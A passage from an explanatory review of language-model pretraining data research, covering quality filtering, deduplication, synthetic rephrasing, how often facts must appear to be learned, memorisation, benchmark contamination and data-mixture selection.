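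Models did best on factual questions when they were larger and trained on less text than standard scaling laws recommend, and best on code when they were smaller and trained on more. The pattern held on test sets kept aside until the hypothesis had been formed, and it also fits Allen-Zhu's MMLU scores.

One possible explanation is the training mix, which was 58.4 percent knowledge-rich documents and only 19.9 percent code. A model that sees little code per billion tokens may need more tokens to learn to program. Roberts and colleagues tested this at their smallest budget by raising the code share from about 11 percent to over 80 percent, and the knowledge share from about 22 to 85 percent. A larger share of relevant data increased the best model size for both skills, so the mix explains part of the difference. But at equal shares, knowledge still needed more parameters than code, and the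 best sizes matched only when the mix contained about 2.1 times as much code as knowledge.

They suggest that facts are harder to compress. A programming language has rules that a model can learn once and apply everywhere, whereas knowing one chemist's birthplace doesn't help predict another's. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly. They also ran the experiments on the mix at only one budget, because larger ones would have required over a thousand more models.

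These results complicate the scaling laws that developers use to choose a model's size. Loss on held-out text is an average over many skills, and the model size that minimizes it depends on which text the developer holds out. At the smallest compute budget, the choice of held-out text changed the recommended number of parameters by over 30 percent with the standard data mix and by almost 50 percent with some other mixes. The difference was still above 10 percent at the three largest budgets.

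### Whether code improves reasoning

Code typically makes up 10 to 30 percent of a pretraining corpus, and many developers expect it to help with more than programming. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) lists the usual reasons: code is logically consistent, builds complex structures from simple parts, and is less ambiguous than ordinary language. Earlier experiments seemed to confirm this. Aryabumi and colleagues, for example, found the best overall performance when about a quarter of the corpus was code.

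*What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) argues that such studies defined code too broadly. Aryabumi and colleagues counted markup such as HTML and Markdown as code, although a web page in Markdown may be mostly explanation. Zhao and colleagues built a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens and separated standalone programs from text that mixes code with prose, such as programming tutorials. They removed only the standalone programs, replaced them with more text from the remaining sources, and trained a second model on the same number of tokens.

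As expected, the model trained with code scored higher on programming than the one trained without it, but it scored 14.38 percent lower on average across mathematical benchmarks. Code raised the score by 0.4 percent on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but lowered it by 22.64 percent on MATH, which contains competition problems, and by 47.16 percent on OlympiadBench. These seem to be relative changes, so a modest drop from a low score can look very large.

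When Zhao and colleagues removed the code, the model received more mathematics, books and encyclopedia text instead. They describe their comparison as the effect of substitution within a fixed budget. Their result means that standalone code helps with hard mathematics less than the text that would otherwise replace it, not that reading code damages mathematical ability. A developer with spare computing power but no more mathematical text could face a different choice.

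Other evidence also points to a mixed effect. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared billion-parameter models trained on nine mixtures with 25, 35 or 45 percent code. Models trained on more code tended to score lower on HellaSwag and PIQA (correlations of −0.94 and −0.77) and somewhat higher on SIQA, a test of social reasoning (0.51). Zhao and colleagues also found that HellaSwag and PIQA scores were a little over 2 percent lower with code. The lower scores are plausible because programs contain few descriptions of how objects behave. With only nine mixtures, the positive correlation is much less secure than the negative ones.

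The broad claim that code improves reasoning therefore looks wrong for standalone programs. The gains in earlier studies may have come from text that explains a problem and works through it in code. Zhao and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this but does not prove it, because they trained both models on such text. Mathematical text raised scores on the competitive programming benchmark CodeForces by 37.11 percent but lowered them by 17.30 percent on CruxEval, which tests reasoning about code.

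### What "quality" means

The quality of a text may depend on the task, so that a document can be excellent for one task and useless for another. Developers often speak as if quality were a property of the text alone, which would mean that a good document improves a model whatever its users later want from it.

An editor would rate the expert articles in the 1911 *Britannica* much higher than BabyLM, whose average document is under nine words long, but that judgement would not have predicted how well models learn from each. Vaira and colleagues found that models trained on BabyLM were better at grammar than models trained on the *Britannica*, and that the two were essentially tied on a test of world knowledge.

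Mixing the text closest to the target with other text can work better than using it alone. *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026) mixed mathematical web pages with a dataset of worked reasoning and trained models with 150 million parameters. Loss on GSM8K, a test of mathematical reasoning, was lowest when the reasoning data made up 20 percent of the mix, and higher when the models were trained on reasoning data alone.

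In practice, quality usually means the score that a filter gives to a document, so the answer depends on how developers build the filter.

### How a quality filter works

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method for selecting training text from the web. The developer starts with a huge web crawl and a small reference set of text that seems good, such as encyclopedia articles or model answers to questions. A program converts each document into a list of numbers that represents its content (384 numbers in the paper's experiments). The developer then takes equal numbers of documents from the two sources and trains a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier gives every page in the crawl a score between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the page is to come from the reference set. The developer keeps only the top-scoring fraction,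 perhaps 10 percent.

An ideal classifier would give document $x$ the score

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)},$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ and $p_{\text{web}}$ are the probabilities of finding such a document in the reference set and in the crawl. Suppose tutorials make up 1 percent of the reference set and 0.1 percent of the web, while news reports make up 5 percent of both. A tutorial scores 0.91 and a news report scores 0.5. The filter prefers the tutorial, even though news is five times as common in the reference set. It selects text that is unusual for the web, which is different from imitating the reference set.

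Nait Saada and colleagues confirmed this with models of 350 million parameters. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. But with most reference sets, stricter filtering eventually made the models worse at predicting the reference set itself. For two sets, the strictest filters led to a higher loss on the reference text than no filter. The filter had in effect left out the part of the reference set that resembles ordinary web text.

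They also tested whether the score measures a general kind of quality. If text A is better than text B in itself, a model trained on A might predict B better than a model trained on the same amount of B. They found this effect when they made text worse by shuffling the tokens in some documents. Models trained on text with less shuffling mostly predicted the more shuffled text better than models trained on that text did, except when the training text contained no shuffled documents. They did not find the effect among texts ranked by a filter. The score seems to measure style and subject, and filtering works largely because the selected style and subject suit the benchmarks.

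Scrambled sentences and leftover website menus are poor training material for nearly any purpose. Among coherent documents, though, quality depends mostly on what the model is meant to do, so a developer who chooses a reference set for judging quality also chooses which abilities to favour.

### Controlled comparisons of filters

Before 2024, researchers often compared datasets by comparing finished models, which also differed in architecture and training. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) fixed the training recipe and let only the data vary. It supplied 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, set five training budgets, and scored every model on 53 tasks.

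DataComp-LM reports 416 baseline experiments, which showed how much the details of a filter matter. Among 7-billion-parameter models trained on 280 billion tokens, MMLU accuracy ranged from 35 to 44 percent depending on the filter. The best classifier tested was a simple one based on pairs of adjacent words and trained on carefully chosen examples. Human judgements of quality were of little help in finding good training data. Better software for converting web pages to text added at least 2.5 points to a benchmark average, before any pages were selected.

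The final dataset, DCLM-Baseline, has 3.8 trillion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens of it scored 64 percent on MMLU. Llama 3 8B, trained with 6.6 times as much computation, scored 66 percent.

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) used a similar approach at the AI company Hugging Face in *The FineWeb Datasets*. They trained over 70 models, two on each version of the data to reduce the effect of a lucky sample. FineWeb contains 15 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl. A classifier that rates educational value reduced it to the 1.3 trillion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, and models trained on this smaller set did much better on MMLU and ARC. One would expect this from a filter whose target resembles a school exam. The table above shows the limits of such a filter, since models trained on C4 did better on everyday scenes and physical common sense.

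Newer pipelines use the same basic method with more elaborate scores. Zhao and colleagues rated text on more than 300 metrics, dropped text that fell below a threshold, and used the ratings to decide how often to sample the rest. Filtering has also spread beyond English. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) applies classifiers to FineWeb2, a multilingual successor to FineWeb, trains a billion-parameter model on each selection, and ranks the filters by their average position across benchmarks. The ranking depends on the choice of benchmarks, so it too measures quality relative to a target.

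### A filter that helps one ability and harms another

Zhao and colleagues also trained a classifier to distinguish code from other writing, then used it to find mathematical documents with a code-like structure. These documents were about five times as long as those in a standard mathematics corpus and contained more steps per derivation. They replaced part of the ordinary mathematical text with these documents and kept the total amount of mathematics the same.

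Scores rose by 23.17 percent on MATH and 47.78 percent on OlympiadBench, but fell by 6.29 percent on GSM8K and 2.00 percent on CMath, which have simpler problems. Zhao and colleagues think that long, structured derivations interfere with problems a model could solve directly in plain language. Length could also be responsible, since the filter selected for length and structure together. A developer who tested only on GSM8K or only on competition problems would have misjudged the filter.

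A cruder filter, used to build C4, drops every page that contains a curly bracket, which removes a large share of pages with program code. Penedo and colleagues found that this filter slightly improved scores on HellaSwag. That benchmark tests understanding of everyday scenes, so it doesn't measure the programming ability a model loses when code is removed from its training data.

### Whether filtering is needed at all

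In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) question whether developers should filter web text at all. They randomly sampled 670 million tokens from the DataComp-LM pool and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2.1 and 50.4 percent of the sample. They then trained models of increasing size for increasing numbers of epochs and recorded the lowest loss they could reach with each version, however much computation that took.

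Filtering gave better results with small models and short training. But for models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered sample eventually beat all five filtered versions. Mohri and colleagues also added random strings of letters to the training data, which hurt small models but did less harm as the models grew. Adding web pages with their words in random order helped the larger models, probably because a scrambled sentence about France and Paris still shows that the two words are related.

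They suggest that a large model can use different parts of its parameters for good and bad text, while a small model has to use the same parameters for both. They prove this for a much simpler kind of model, in which the good and bad inputs are perfectly separable.

This is consistent with DataComp-LM, because text is much scarcer in Mohri and colleagues' experiment. In DataComp-LM, the pool holds about 57 times as many tokens as the training run uses, so a filter that keeps 2.1 percent still leaves enough for a full run without repetition. In Mohri and colleagues' experiment, the same filter leaves only 14 million tokens, so the model must train on them many times. Filtering helps when a developer has more text than it has the computing power to train on, and hurts when text is the scarcer resource.

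At present, developers of large models still benefit from filtering the raw web. For the whole pool of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict that training on unfiltered text would overtake training on text from one common filter at about $10^{30}$ operations. That is 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current pretraining runs and ten times a forecast they cite for 2030. The prediction is very uncertain because it extrapolates from samples of at most 10 billion tokens.

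Mohri and colleagues' results also don't cover text that is well written but false. They expect a model that often reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" to learn the wrong capital. They searched Common Crawl for documents related to four MMLU subjects and had a language model classify them. Documents that supported the correct answer were at least ten times as common as documents that contradicted it. This is reassuring for those subjects, but the check was brief, and false text could be more common on contested or obscure ones.

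### Deduplication

The web contains many copies of the same page, and deduplication removes the extra ones. This reduces the harm from uncontrolled repetition and makes a model less likely to memorise passages word for word. Removing copies also changes the mix of sources. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models trained on The Pile fell on a slightly different loss curve from models trained on its deduplicated version.

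Exact copies are easy to find, but many pages differ only in a date or an advertisement. Penedo and colleagues used MinHash, which compares short numerical fingerprints of each document's five-word sequences. They computed 112 fingerprints per document and divided them into 14 groups of 8. Two documents count as duplicates if all 8 fingerprints match in at least one group. If the documents share a fraction $s$ of their five-word sequences, the probability of this is

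$$1 - (1 - s^{8})^{14}.$$

The method detects about 5 percent of pairs that share half their sequences, 77 percent of pairs that share three-quarters, and nearly all pairs that share nine-tenths.

Removing more duplicates does not always improve a corpus. Penedo and colleagues first deduplicated all 96 snapshots together, which left 4 trillion tokens, and models trained on the result were hardly better than models trained with the duplicates. To find out why, they looked at one snapshot from 2013. Deduplication had removed about 90 percent of it, mostly pages that also appeared in later snapshots. They trained one model on the remaining pages and another on the removed pages, after deduplicating the removed pages among themselves. The model trained on the removed pages was better. The remaining pages contained more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted text.

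A page that stays online for years is probably more useful than one that appears once, so the number of copies of a page is some evidence of its quality. When Penedo and colleagues deduplicated each snapshot separately, they kept 20 trillion tokens and matched RefinedWeb, a strong dataset they used for comparison. They suspect that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing pages with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing pages with fewer than about a hundred copies can do harm.

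Their experiment is a weak test of how those remaining copies would affect a full training run. The test models trained on 350 billion tokens sampled from 20 trillion, so even a page with a copy in all 96 snapshots would appear less than twice on average. A model trained on the whole dataset would train on all 96 copies. Chudnovsky and colleagues' results on partial repetition suggest that this much repetition could matter, though the best number of copies to keep is an open question. The choice of method seems less important, since Li and colleagues found a difference of at most 0.2 points between the two techniques they compared.

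### Synthetic rephrasing

A developer can have a language model rewrite a poor web page instead of discarding it, for example as a clear explanation or a set of questions and answers. Ideally, the facts stay the same and the form gets closer to what users will ask for. When text is scarce, training on several rewritten versions of a passage may also be more useful than repeating the original.

Results from training on synthetic data are promising but hard to interpret. In the Nvidia runs that Allen-Zhu describes, the rewritten corpus Nemotron-CC did better than DCLM. But the two corpora also differ in filtering, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of rewriting alone. For code, Aryabumi and colleagues found, according to Zhao and colleagues, that high-quality synthetic programs are more effective than large quantities of web code.

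Nait Saada and colleagues give a reason to doubt that producing more text in the style of a good reference set is the best use of effort. They built a reference set large enough to train on without repetition, and a model trained on it reached 50.1 percent accuracy. They then filtered the web again with that set as the target, and a model trained on the selected pages reached 53.8 percent. Selecting from varied web text worked better than training on plenty of reference text, though they didn't test synthetic text.

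Mohri and colleagues point out that the case for synthetic text depends on why unfiltered web pages help large models. If the pages contain information that filters throw away, a developer who trains only on rewritten versions of the best pages loses that information, and unfiltered text would still produce better models with enough computation. If the unfiltered pages mainly prevent overfitting, synthetic text could be better at any scale. Rewriting can also introduce errors that are harder to filter out than ordinary web junk, because a model that invents details while rephrasing a page states them in the style of reliable text, and a filter based on style would give them a high score.

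## How often a fact or skill must appear before a model learns it

Filtering, deduplication and rewriting change how often each fact appears in a corpus. This matters because a model may learn a fact that appears thousands of times in its training data but miss one that appears five times. Researchers have studied this effect by counting how often facts appear in real corpora and by adding invented facts to training data.

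### Counting the documents behind an answer

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues compared models' accuracy on trivia questions with the number of training documents relevant to each question. They counted a document as relevant if it mentioned both the main person, place or thing in the question and the one in the answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", a relevant document mentions Dante and Florence.

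The count is crude because it includes many documents that don't answer the question. When the researchers read a sample of 300 matched documents, 33 percent contained enough information to answer the question and another 27 percent contained something relevant. A count of 100 therefore means roughly 33 documents that give the answer.

Accuracy rose steadily with the number of relevant training documents. BLOOM, an open multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 percent of questions with ten relevant documents and over 55 percent of questions with 10,000. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest, which has 560 million parameters.

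Models may do worse on questions about rare facts because those questions are harder. Kandpal and colleagues tested this by giving human annotators the questions along with background text, and the annotators did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents. This makes difficulty a less likely explanation, but the comparison is still between different questions, which could differ in other ways.

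The causal evidence comes from a retraining experiment by Kandpal and colleagues. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, grouped questions by how many relevant documents C4 contained, and chose 100 from each group. They then deleted every document relevant to those questions and trained a second model on what remained. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had had many relevant documents, which shows that the model's answers depended on them. It barely changed on questions that had had few, most of which the first model already got wrong. But the deletions removed about 30 percent of C4 and the second model trained for 30 percent fewer steps, so part of the drop may come from the shorter run. The experiment also compares only all of a question's documents with none, so the evidence on what happens when a fact goes from ten mentions to a hundred is still correlational.

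*NanoKnow* (2026) found the same correlation when counting only documents verified to contain the answer. The model nanochat, trained on FineWeb-Edu, was more than twice as accurate when over 50 documents contained the answer as when one to five did.

### Rare facts in current models

Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated BLOOM's accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents and estimated that a model would need over $10^{18}$ parameters to answer them as accurately as people do. Recent results suggest that this estimate is far too high, although they are based on different questions.

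In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on 1,094 facts taken from web pages that a quality filter had rejected. They chose facts on which sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910, and asked the models about them without providing any documents. The best model, Kimi K3, gave both answers on 52.4 percent of questions, and gave at least one of them and no wrong answer on 97.6 percent. Small models did far worse. In the Qwen3.5 family, the failure rate fell from 81.4 percent at 2 billion parameters to 8.5 percent at 397 billion.

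These facts may be less rare than their source suggests, because Pan and colleagues kept only questions for which they could also find authoritative support elsewhere, such as on Wikipedia. Each question also had two acceptable answers, so the gap between recalling one and recalling both is more informative about frequency. Models were more likely to give both when more documents supported the less common answer.

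In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) tested facts across a wider range of obscurity, from those that a model with half a billion parameters can recall to the research fields of computer scientists with a few dozen citations. Across 93 open-weight models, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. On the most obscure of the seven levels, the best models scored only 22 to 28 percent, and some of that was guessing.

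Newer models were hardly more accurate than older ones of the same size. Among 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. By contrast, Li cites an estimate that the number of parameters needed for a given score on standard benchmarks halves every three and a half months. He argues that better training can fit a skill into fewer parameters, but not an arbitrary fact, such as the year a contest began.

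This is plausible, but the design of Li's test partly creates the relation to model size. He sorted questions into levels by which of six increasingly capable models could answer them, and dropped questions that a weaker model got right and a stronger one got wrong. The test also counts refusals as failures, so a model that refuses more often can score lower than another that has learned no more. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61.9 percent, about 12 points below Opus 4.6, and Li attributes such declines mostly to refusals.

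### How many facts fit in a model

If facts take up space, it should be possible to measure how much. In 2024, Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li did this by training models on biographies of invented people. Each biography gives a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work, all chosen at random except the place of work, which follows from the employer. Because the researchers knew how many values each attribute could take, they could calculate the information in the dataset exactly. A choice among $n$ equally likely values carries $\log_2 n$ bits:

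| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.0 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.6 |
| University | 300 | 8.2 |
| Subject | 100 | 6.6 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.0 |

One person's attributes carry about 47 bits. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, in varied wording, models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter. When each fact appeared 100 times, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined.

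In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on random strings and measured all the information the models retained about those strings. The lower figure describes facts that a model can also use to answer questions, so the two results don't conflict.

Both experiments trained models only on the material to be stored, whereas in ordinary pretraining, facts compete with everything else in the corpus.

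### A threshold in the mixture

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies with FineWeb-Edu web text and varied the mixing ratio, the share of training tokens drawn from the biographies. Each biography gave five attributes, in sentences whose order and wording changed every time. To test a model, the researchers gave it the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and counted the answer as correct only if it matched exactly.

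The smallest main experiment used a model with 70 million parameters and 320,000 biographies. In the table, accuracy in the 32-billion-token rows is the average of three runs. The mixing ratio and the length of the run determine how many times each biography appears.

| Mixing ratio | Training tokens | Appearances of each biography | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 32 billion | about 100 | 0.4% |
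| 0.20 | 32 billion | about 200 | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 32 billion | about 250 | 0.8% |
| 0.30 | 32 billion | about 300 | 7.3% |
| 0.35 | 32 billion | about 350 | 27.5% |
| 0.40 | 32 billion | about 400 | 40.4% |
| 0.45 | 32 billion | about 450 | 58.1% |
| 0.20 | 512 billion | about 3,000 | near zero |

An accuracy of 0.4 percent is roughly what guessing would give. At a ratio of 0.4, the model learned a good share of the facts from about 400 appearances of each biography, while at 0.2 it learned almost nothing from 3,000. The number of times a biography appeared per token of training mattered much more than the total number of appearances. Forty mentions of a drug interaction in 100 billion tokens are therefore not equivalent to forty in 10 billion.

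A model with 410 million parameters, trained on four times as many biographies, behaved similarly. Its accuracy stayed near zero up to a ratio of 0.3 and reached 80 percent at 0.4. At a ratio of 0.2, accuracy was still near zero after four times as much training, when each biography had appeared about 200 times, even though about 100 appearances had been enough at 0.4. Gu and colleagues also saw sudden jumps in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using far fewer biographies and shorter runs. When they kept the mixture fixed and made the model larger, accuracy jumped from near zero to over 60 percent past a certain size.

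A model might still reach a given accuracy below the threshold if trained long enough, but the amount of training required soon becomes prohibitive. At ratios above 0.4, the training needed grew in proportion to $1/r$, where $r$ is the mixing ratio, as expected if only the number of appearances mattered. Below 0.4, it grew much faster. At a ratio of 0.25, the small model needed more than twice as many steps as predicted by an exponential curve fitted to the higher ratios.

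### Why limited capacity produces a threshold

The small model had more than enough capacity for the biographies. If each carries about 47 bits, all 320,000 total 15 million bits, roughly a tenth of the model's capacity at 2 bits per parameter. Gu and colleagues argue that the model used its capacity for web text instead because that lowered the total loss more.

Suppose a model can store $M$ bits in total and uses $m$ of them for biographies. Let $p$ be how often a particular fact comes up per prediction in the biography data. A stored bit of information about that fact saves one bit of loss every time the fact comes up. Biographies make up a share $r$ of the training data, so each bit spent on them lowers the total loss by

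$$rp.$$

All the facts are equally common, so this value stays constant until the model has stored every one.

Web text gives diminishing returns. Its loss follows a power law, $C + A(M-m)^{-\alpha}$, much like the size term in the Chinchilla law. The most useful patterns come first, and each further bit saves less than the one before. The value of one more bit spent on web text is the slope of that curve, weighted by the share of web text:

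$$(1-r)\,\alpha A\,(M-m)^{-(\alpha+1)}.$$

A model that minimises total loss puts each bit where it saves most. It stores no biographies at all if, with its whole capacity devoted to web text, the next bit of web text would still be worth more than $rp$. The critical ratio $r_c$ is the point where the two values are equal at $m=0$:

$$\frac{r_c}{1-r_c} = \frac{\alpha A}{p\,M^{\alpha+1}}.$$

When $r_c$ is small, it is proportional to $M^{-(\alpha+1)}$, where $M$ is model size. A larger model has already learned the more valuable patterns in web text, so it can use its next bit of capacity for a rarer fact. A model learns a single fact only if the fact's frequency in the whole corpus, $rp$, exceeds a threshold that also falls as $M^{-(\alpha+1)}$.

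By the same argument, learning starts suddenly because all the biographies are equally valuable per bit, so they become worth storing at the same critical model size. Beyond that size, all extra capacity goes to biographies until the model has stored them all. Real facts differ in frequency and difficulty, so they cross their thresholds at different points. Average accuracy over thousands of trivia questions can therefore rise smoothly, as it did for Kandpal and colleagues, even if each fact has a fairly sharp threshold.

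Gu and colleagues tested the exponent by dividing 10,000 biographies into 100 groups of different frequencies, training models of several sizes, and finding the frequency at which each model's accuracy dropped below 80 percent. This threshold was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.15. Their fit for web text gave $\alpha = 0.283$, so the theory predicts an exponent of 1.28. A model ten times larger could learn facts about 14 times rarer with the measured exponent, compared with about 19 times rarer with the predicted one.

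They also looked for the pattern in the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, using Wikipedia page views to estimate how often a fact appears in training data. The threshold generally fell with model size as a power law, but at different rates in different families. This evidence is weaker because page views are only a rough guide to frequency.

The theory assumes a perfectly efficient learner that has trained for as long as it needs. Actual training only approximates this, which may be why accuracy in the table rises over a range of ratios instead of jumping to 100 percent. Most of the experiments used a single run per setting, although three runs of the 70-million-parameter experiment gave similar results.

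### Facts alone and facts in a mixture

Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li's constant of 2 bits per parameter fits this account as the special case where no other text competes with the facts for capacity. If every fact is equally common and there is nothing else to learn, all added capacity can store facts, so knowledge grows in proportion to model size.

They also tried adding junk text. When useful text made up one token in eight and each useful fact appeared 100 times, models stored one-twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did with the same number of appearances and no junk. When every useful passage started with a special marker, much as a web page might start with its site's name, models stored half as much as they did without junk. They learned which source was worth storing without anyone labelling it as valuable.

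The two studies seem to disagree about whether longer training helps. In the junk experiment, 1,000 appearances of each fact nearly made up for the junk, while 3,000 appearances did not help Gu and colleagues' small model. The kind of competing text may explain the difference. Web text has so many patterns that a model keeps improving as it devotes more capacity to them, and junk may offer much less to gain. Neither study tests this explanation directly, so 1,000 appearances is not a safe rule for how often any fact must appear.

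A developer can also teach a model more facts by training it on fewer of them. Gu and colleagues' 410-million-parameter model learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies, even when biographies made up 30 percent of the training data. When the researchers kept only a random quarter of the biographies, so that each appeared four times as often, the model correctly answered 23.5 percent of questions about the full set. Keeping 56 percent raised this to 39.8 percent, but at 62.5 percent each biography again appeared too rarely to be learned, and accuracy fell to near zero.

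Shorter wording has a similar effect. Gu and colleagues added compact records of each person's name, birth date and occupation to real Wikipedia biographies, keeping the mixing ratio at 0.1. When the records increased the token count of the biographies by 30 percent, the model learned 20 times as many facts. This is a reason, besides readability, that rewriting text concisely can help a model learn.

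### Whether skills have thresholds

A skill differs from a fact in that many different examples can teach the same procedure. Gu and colleagues took a collection of mathematical web pages, replaced every document containing the word "slope" with worked examples of finding the slope between two points, and mixed the modified collection with web text. Accuracy on slope problems again stayed low until the collection's share of the mix or the model size passed a threshold.

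The model could solve problems it had not seen in training. In a typical run at a ratio of 0.4, it saw fewer than 3.5 million of the 99 million possible problems, yet it solved 60 percent of randomly chosen ones. In a second task, the model had to find the largest of 30 numbers between 0 and 99. A model with 70 million parameters reached 60 percent accuracy after fewer than 3,500 distinct examples, out of $10^{60}$ possible lists. Always answering 99 would be right only 26 percent of the time. So learning a skill depends on how often examples of it appear in total, and no particular problem has to appear.

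Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison in Language Models*, found a threshold for learning a task that combines facts with a procedure, such as saying which of two countries is larger. They trained models with 163 million parameters on 1.1 billion tokens of ordinary text mixed with correct comparisons. Early in training, the models tended to choose whichever country had appeared more often in their data. When comparisons made up 0.01 percent of the data or less, the models then began to favour a position in the question, such as the country named first, and never learned the task. At 0.1 percent, they eventually began to choose by actual size. At 1 percent, they did so much sooner and skipped the position stage.

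Size made the same difference in the OLMo 2 models, which Ai2 trained without added comparisons. The 1- and 7-billion-parameter models kept relying on position, while the 13-billion-parameter model learned to compare areas after about 1 trillion tokens and the 32-billion-parameter model after about 400 billion. The capacity argument predicts this pattern. However, Chan and colleagues trained and tested on the same set of countries in their own main runs, so the small models there could have memorised some of the comparisons.

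How often each country appeared affected learning separately from how many comparisons the models were trained on. China appears 441 million times in the OLMo 2 corpus and Luxembourg 6.8 million times. When Chan and colleagues selected text that mentioned countries about equally often, the early preference for familiar names weakened and the models learned the task sooner. Selecting text this way also changes its subject matter, so frequency may not be the only cause.

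### Memorising and generalising

A model can produce a correct answer because it stored that answer or because it learned something that lets it work the answer out. Morris and colleagues distinguish unintended memorisation, which is the information a model retains about its particular dataset, from generalisation, which is the information it learns about the process that produced the data. A model has to memorise someone's phone number, but if it can add, it can produce the sum of two four-digit numbers without having stored the answer.

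Morris and colleagues trained hundreds of models, with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, on datasets of increasing size. The models memorised datasets that were small enough. Once their capacity was full, they memorised less and began to generalise. This fits the capacity argument, since a rule that helps with a million examples reduces loss far more per bit stored than a million separate answers do. More varied examples can therefore push a model from storing answers towards learning a rule.

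The form of the examples affects what a model learns from them. *LECAT* separates three abilities: repeating a generalisation such as "airplanes are fast", applying it to red airplanes, and adjusting it for airplanes with stronger or broken engines. In its controlled runs, statements about invented groups appeared equally often in the small model's training data in every condition, but their form varied.

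The same number of mentions can teach a model different things, depending on their form. After training only on the plain generalisation, the model learned the statement but showed little sign of learning when it applied. In 90 percent of tests, it gave the expected feature at least as much probability for the group in general as in irrelevant contexts, but a context that should have made the feature more likely did so in only 3 percent of tests. Training on statements that tied the feature to a context raised this second figure to 62 percent but weakened the plain generalisation. A random mixture of all the forms had the best overall score, but it passed only 51 percent of tests, compared with 47 percent for plain repetition.

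### When test questions appear in the training data

Test contamination occurs when benchmark questions or their answers appear in a model's training data. Suppose a model can solve 40 percent of a certain kind of mathematics problem, and a benchmark has 1,000 of them. If the training data included 300 of the problems with their solutions and the model recalls all 300 answers, it will get those right and solve about 280 of the other 700, for a score of about 58 percent. It will still solve only 40 percent of new problems.

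In 2025, Ettinger and colleagues reported training runs for Olmo 3 in which the midtraining data included a mathematics test. In those runs, rewards unrelated to whether answers were correct could raise the model's test score as much as rewards for correct answers. Such rewards contain no information about how to solve a problem, so the likely explanation is that the model had already stored the answers and further training made it more likely to produce them. A developer who saw only the rising score could have concluded that reinforcement learning had improved the model's mathematics.

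The effect of benchmark contamination probably depends on frequency, as other memorisation does. A small model may not memorise a test question that appears once among trillions of web tokens, but it is much more likely to memorise one that many sites have copied or that appears in a short final training stage. If larger models need fewer repetitions, they will also recall rarer leaked questions, so some of their apparent advantage on an old benchmark could come from memorisation.

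Contamination is harder to distinguish from learning in tests of factual knowledge. A model that answers the Dante question because it read that Dante was born in Florence has the knowledge being tested. The score is misleading if the model has stored only the exact question and answer, and fails when asked which famous poet came from Florence. Rewording questions can therefore detect some contamination. For tests of skills, writing new problems of the same difficulty can also detect it. Researchers who plant invented facts in the training data avoid the problem, because the birthplace of a made-up person won't already be on a website the model was trained on.

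## Predicting the effect of a data mixture from small training runs

After choosing and filtering the sources of a corpus, a developer has to decide how much of the training data should come from each. The only certain way to find the best proportions is to train a full-size model on every candidate mixture, which is too expensive. Developers therefore train small models on several mixtures and use the results to predict how a large model will perform.

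### The procedure

*Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes choosing a data mixture as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the model parameters with the lowest loss on a given mixture. The outer problem is to find the mixture whose trained model has the lowest loss on a separate target, such as held-out text of the kind users care about. Solving this exactly would take a full training run for every mixture the developer wanted to try.

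A fixed rule needs less compute than any other substitute, almost none, but it does not account for the target. Proportional sampling gives each source a share of training equal to its share of the available text. Temperature sampling raises each of those shares to the power $1/T$ and rescales them to add up to one, which favours small sources when $T$ is above 1. With $T=2$, a language that makes up 10 percent of a two-language corpus gets 25 percent of the training. Published multilingual models have used values of $T$ from 1.43 to 3.33.

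The alternative is to train small proxy models on different mixtures. The developer measures each proxy model's loss on the target, fits a formula that predicts loss from the shares in the mixture, and searches for the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. To test whether the formula works for new mixtures at the same scale, the developer can use it to predict the loss of proxy models that were left out of the fit. Training a larger model on the chosen mixture tests whether the forecast also holds at a larger scale, which is much harder to achieve.

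### The exponential law

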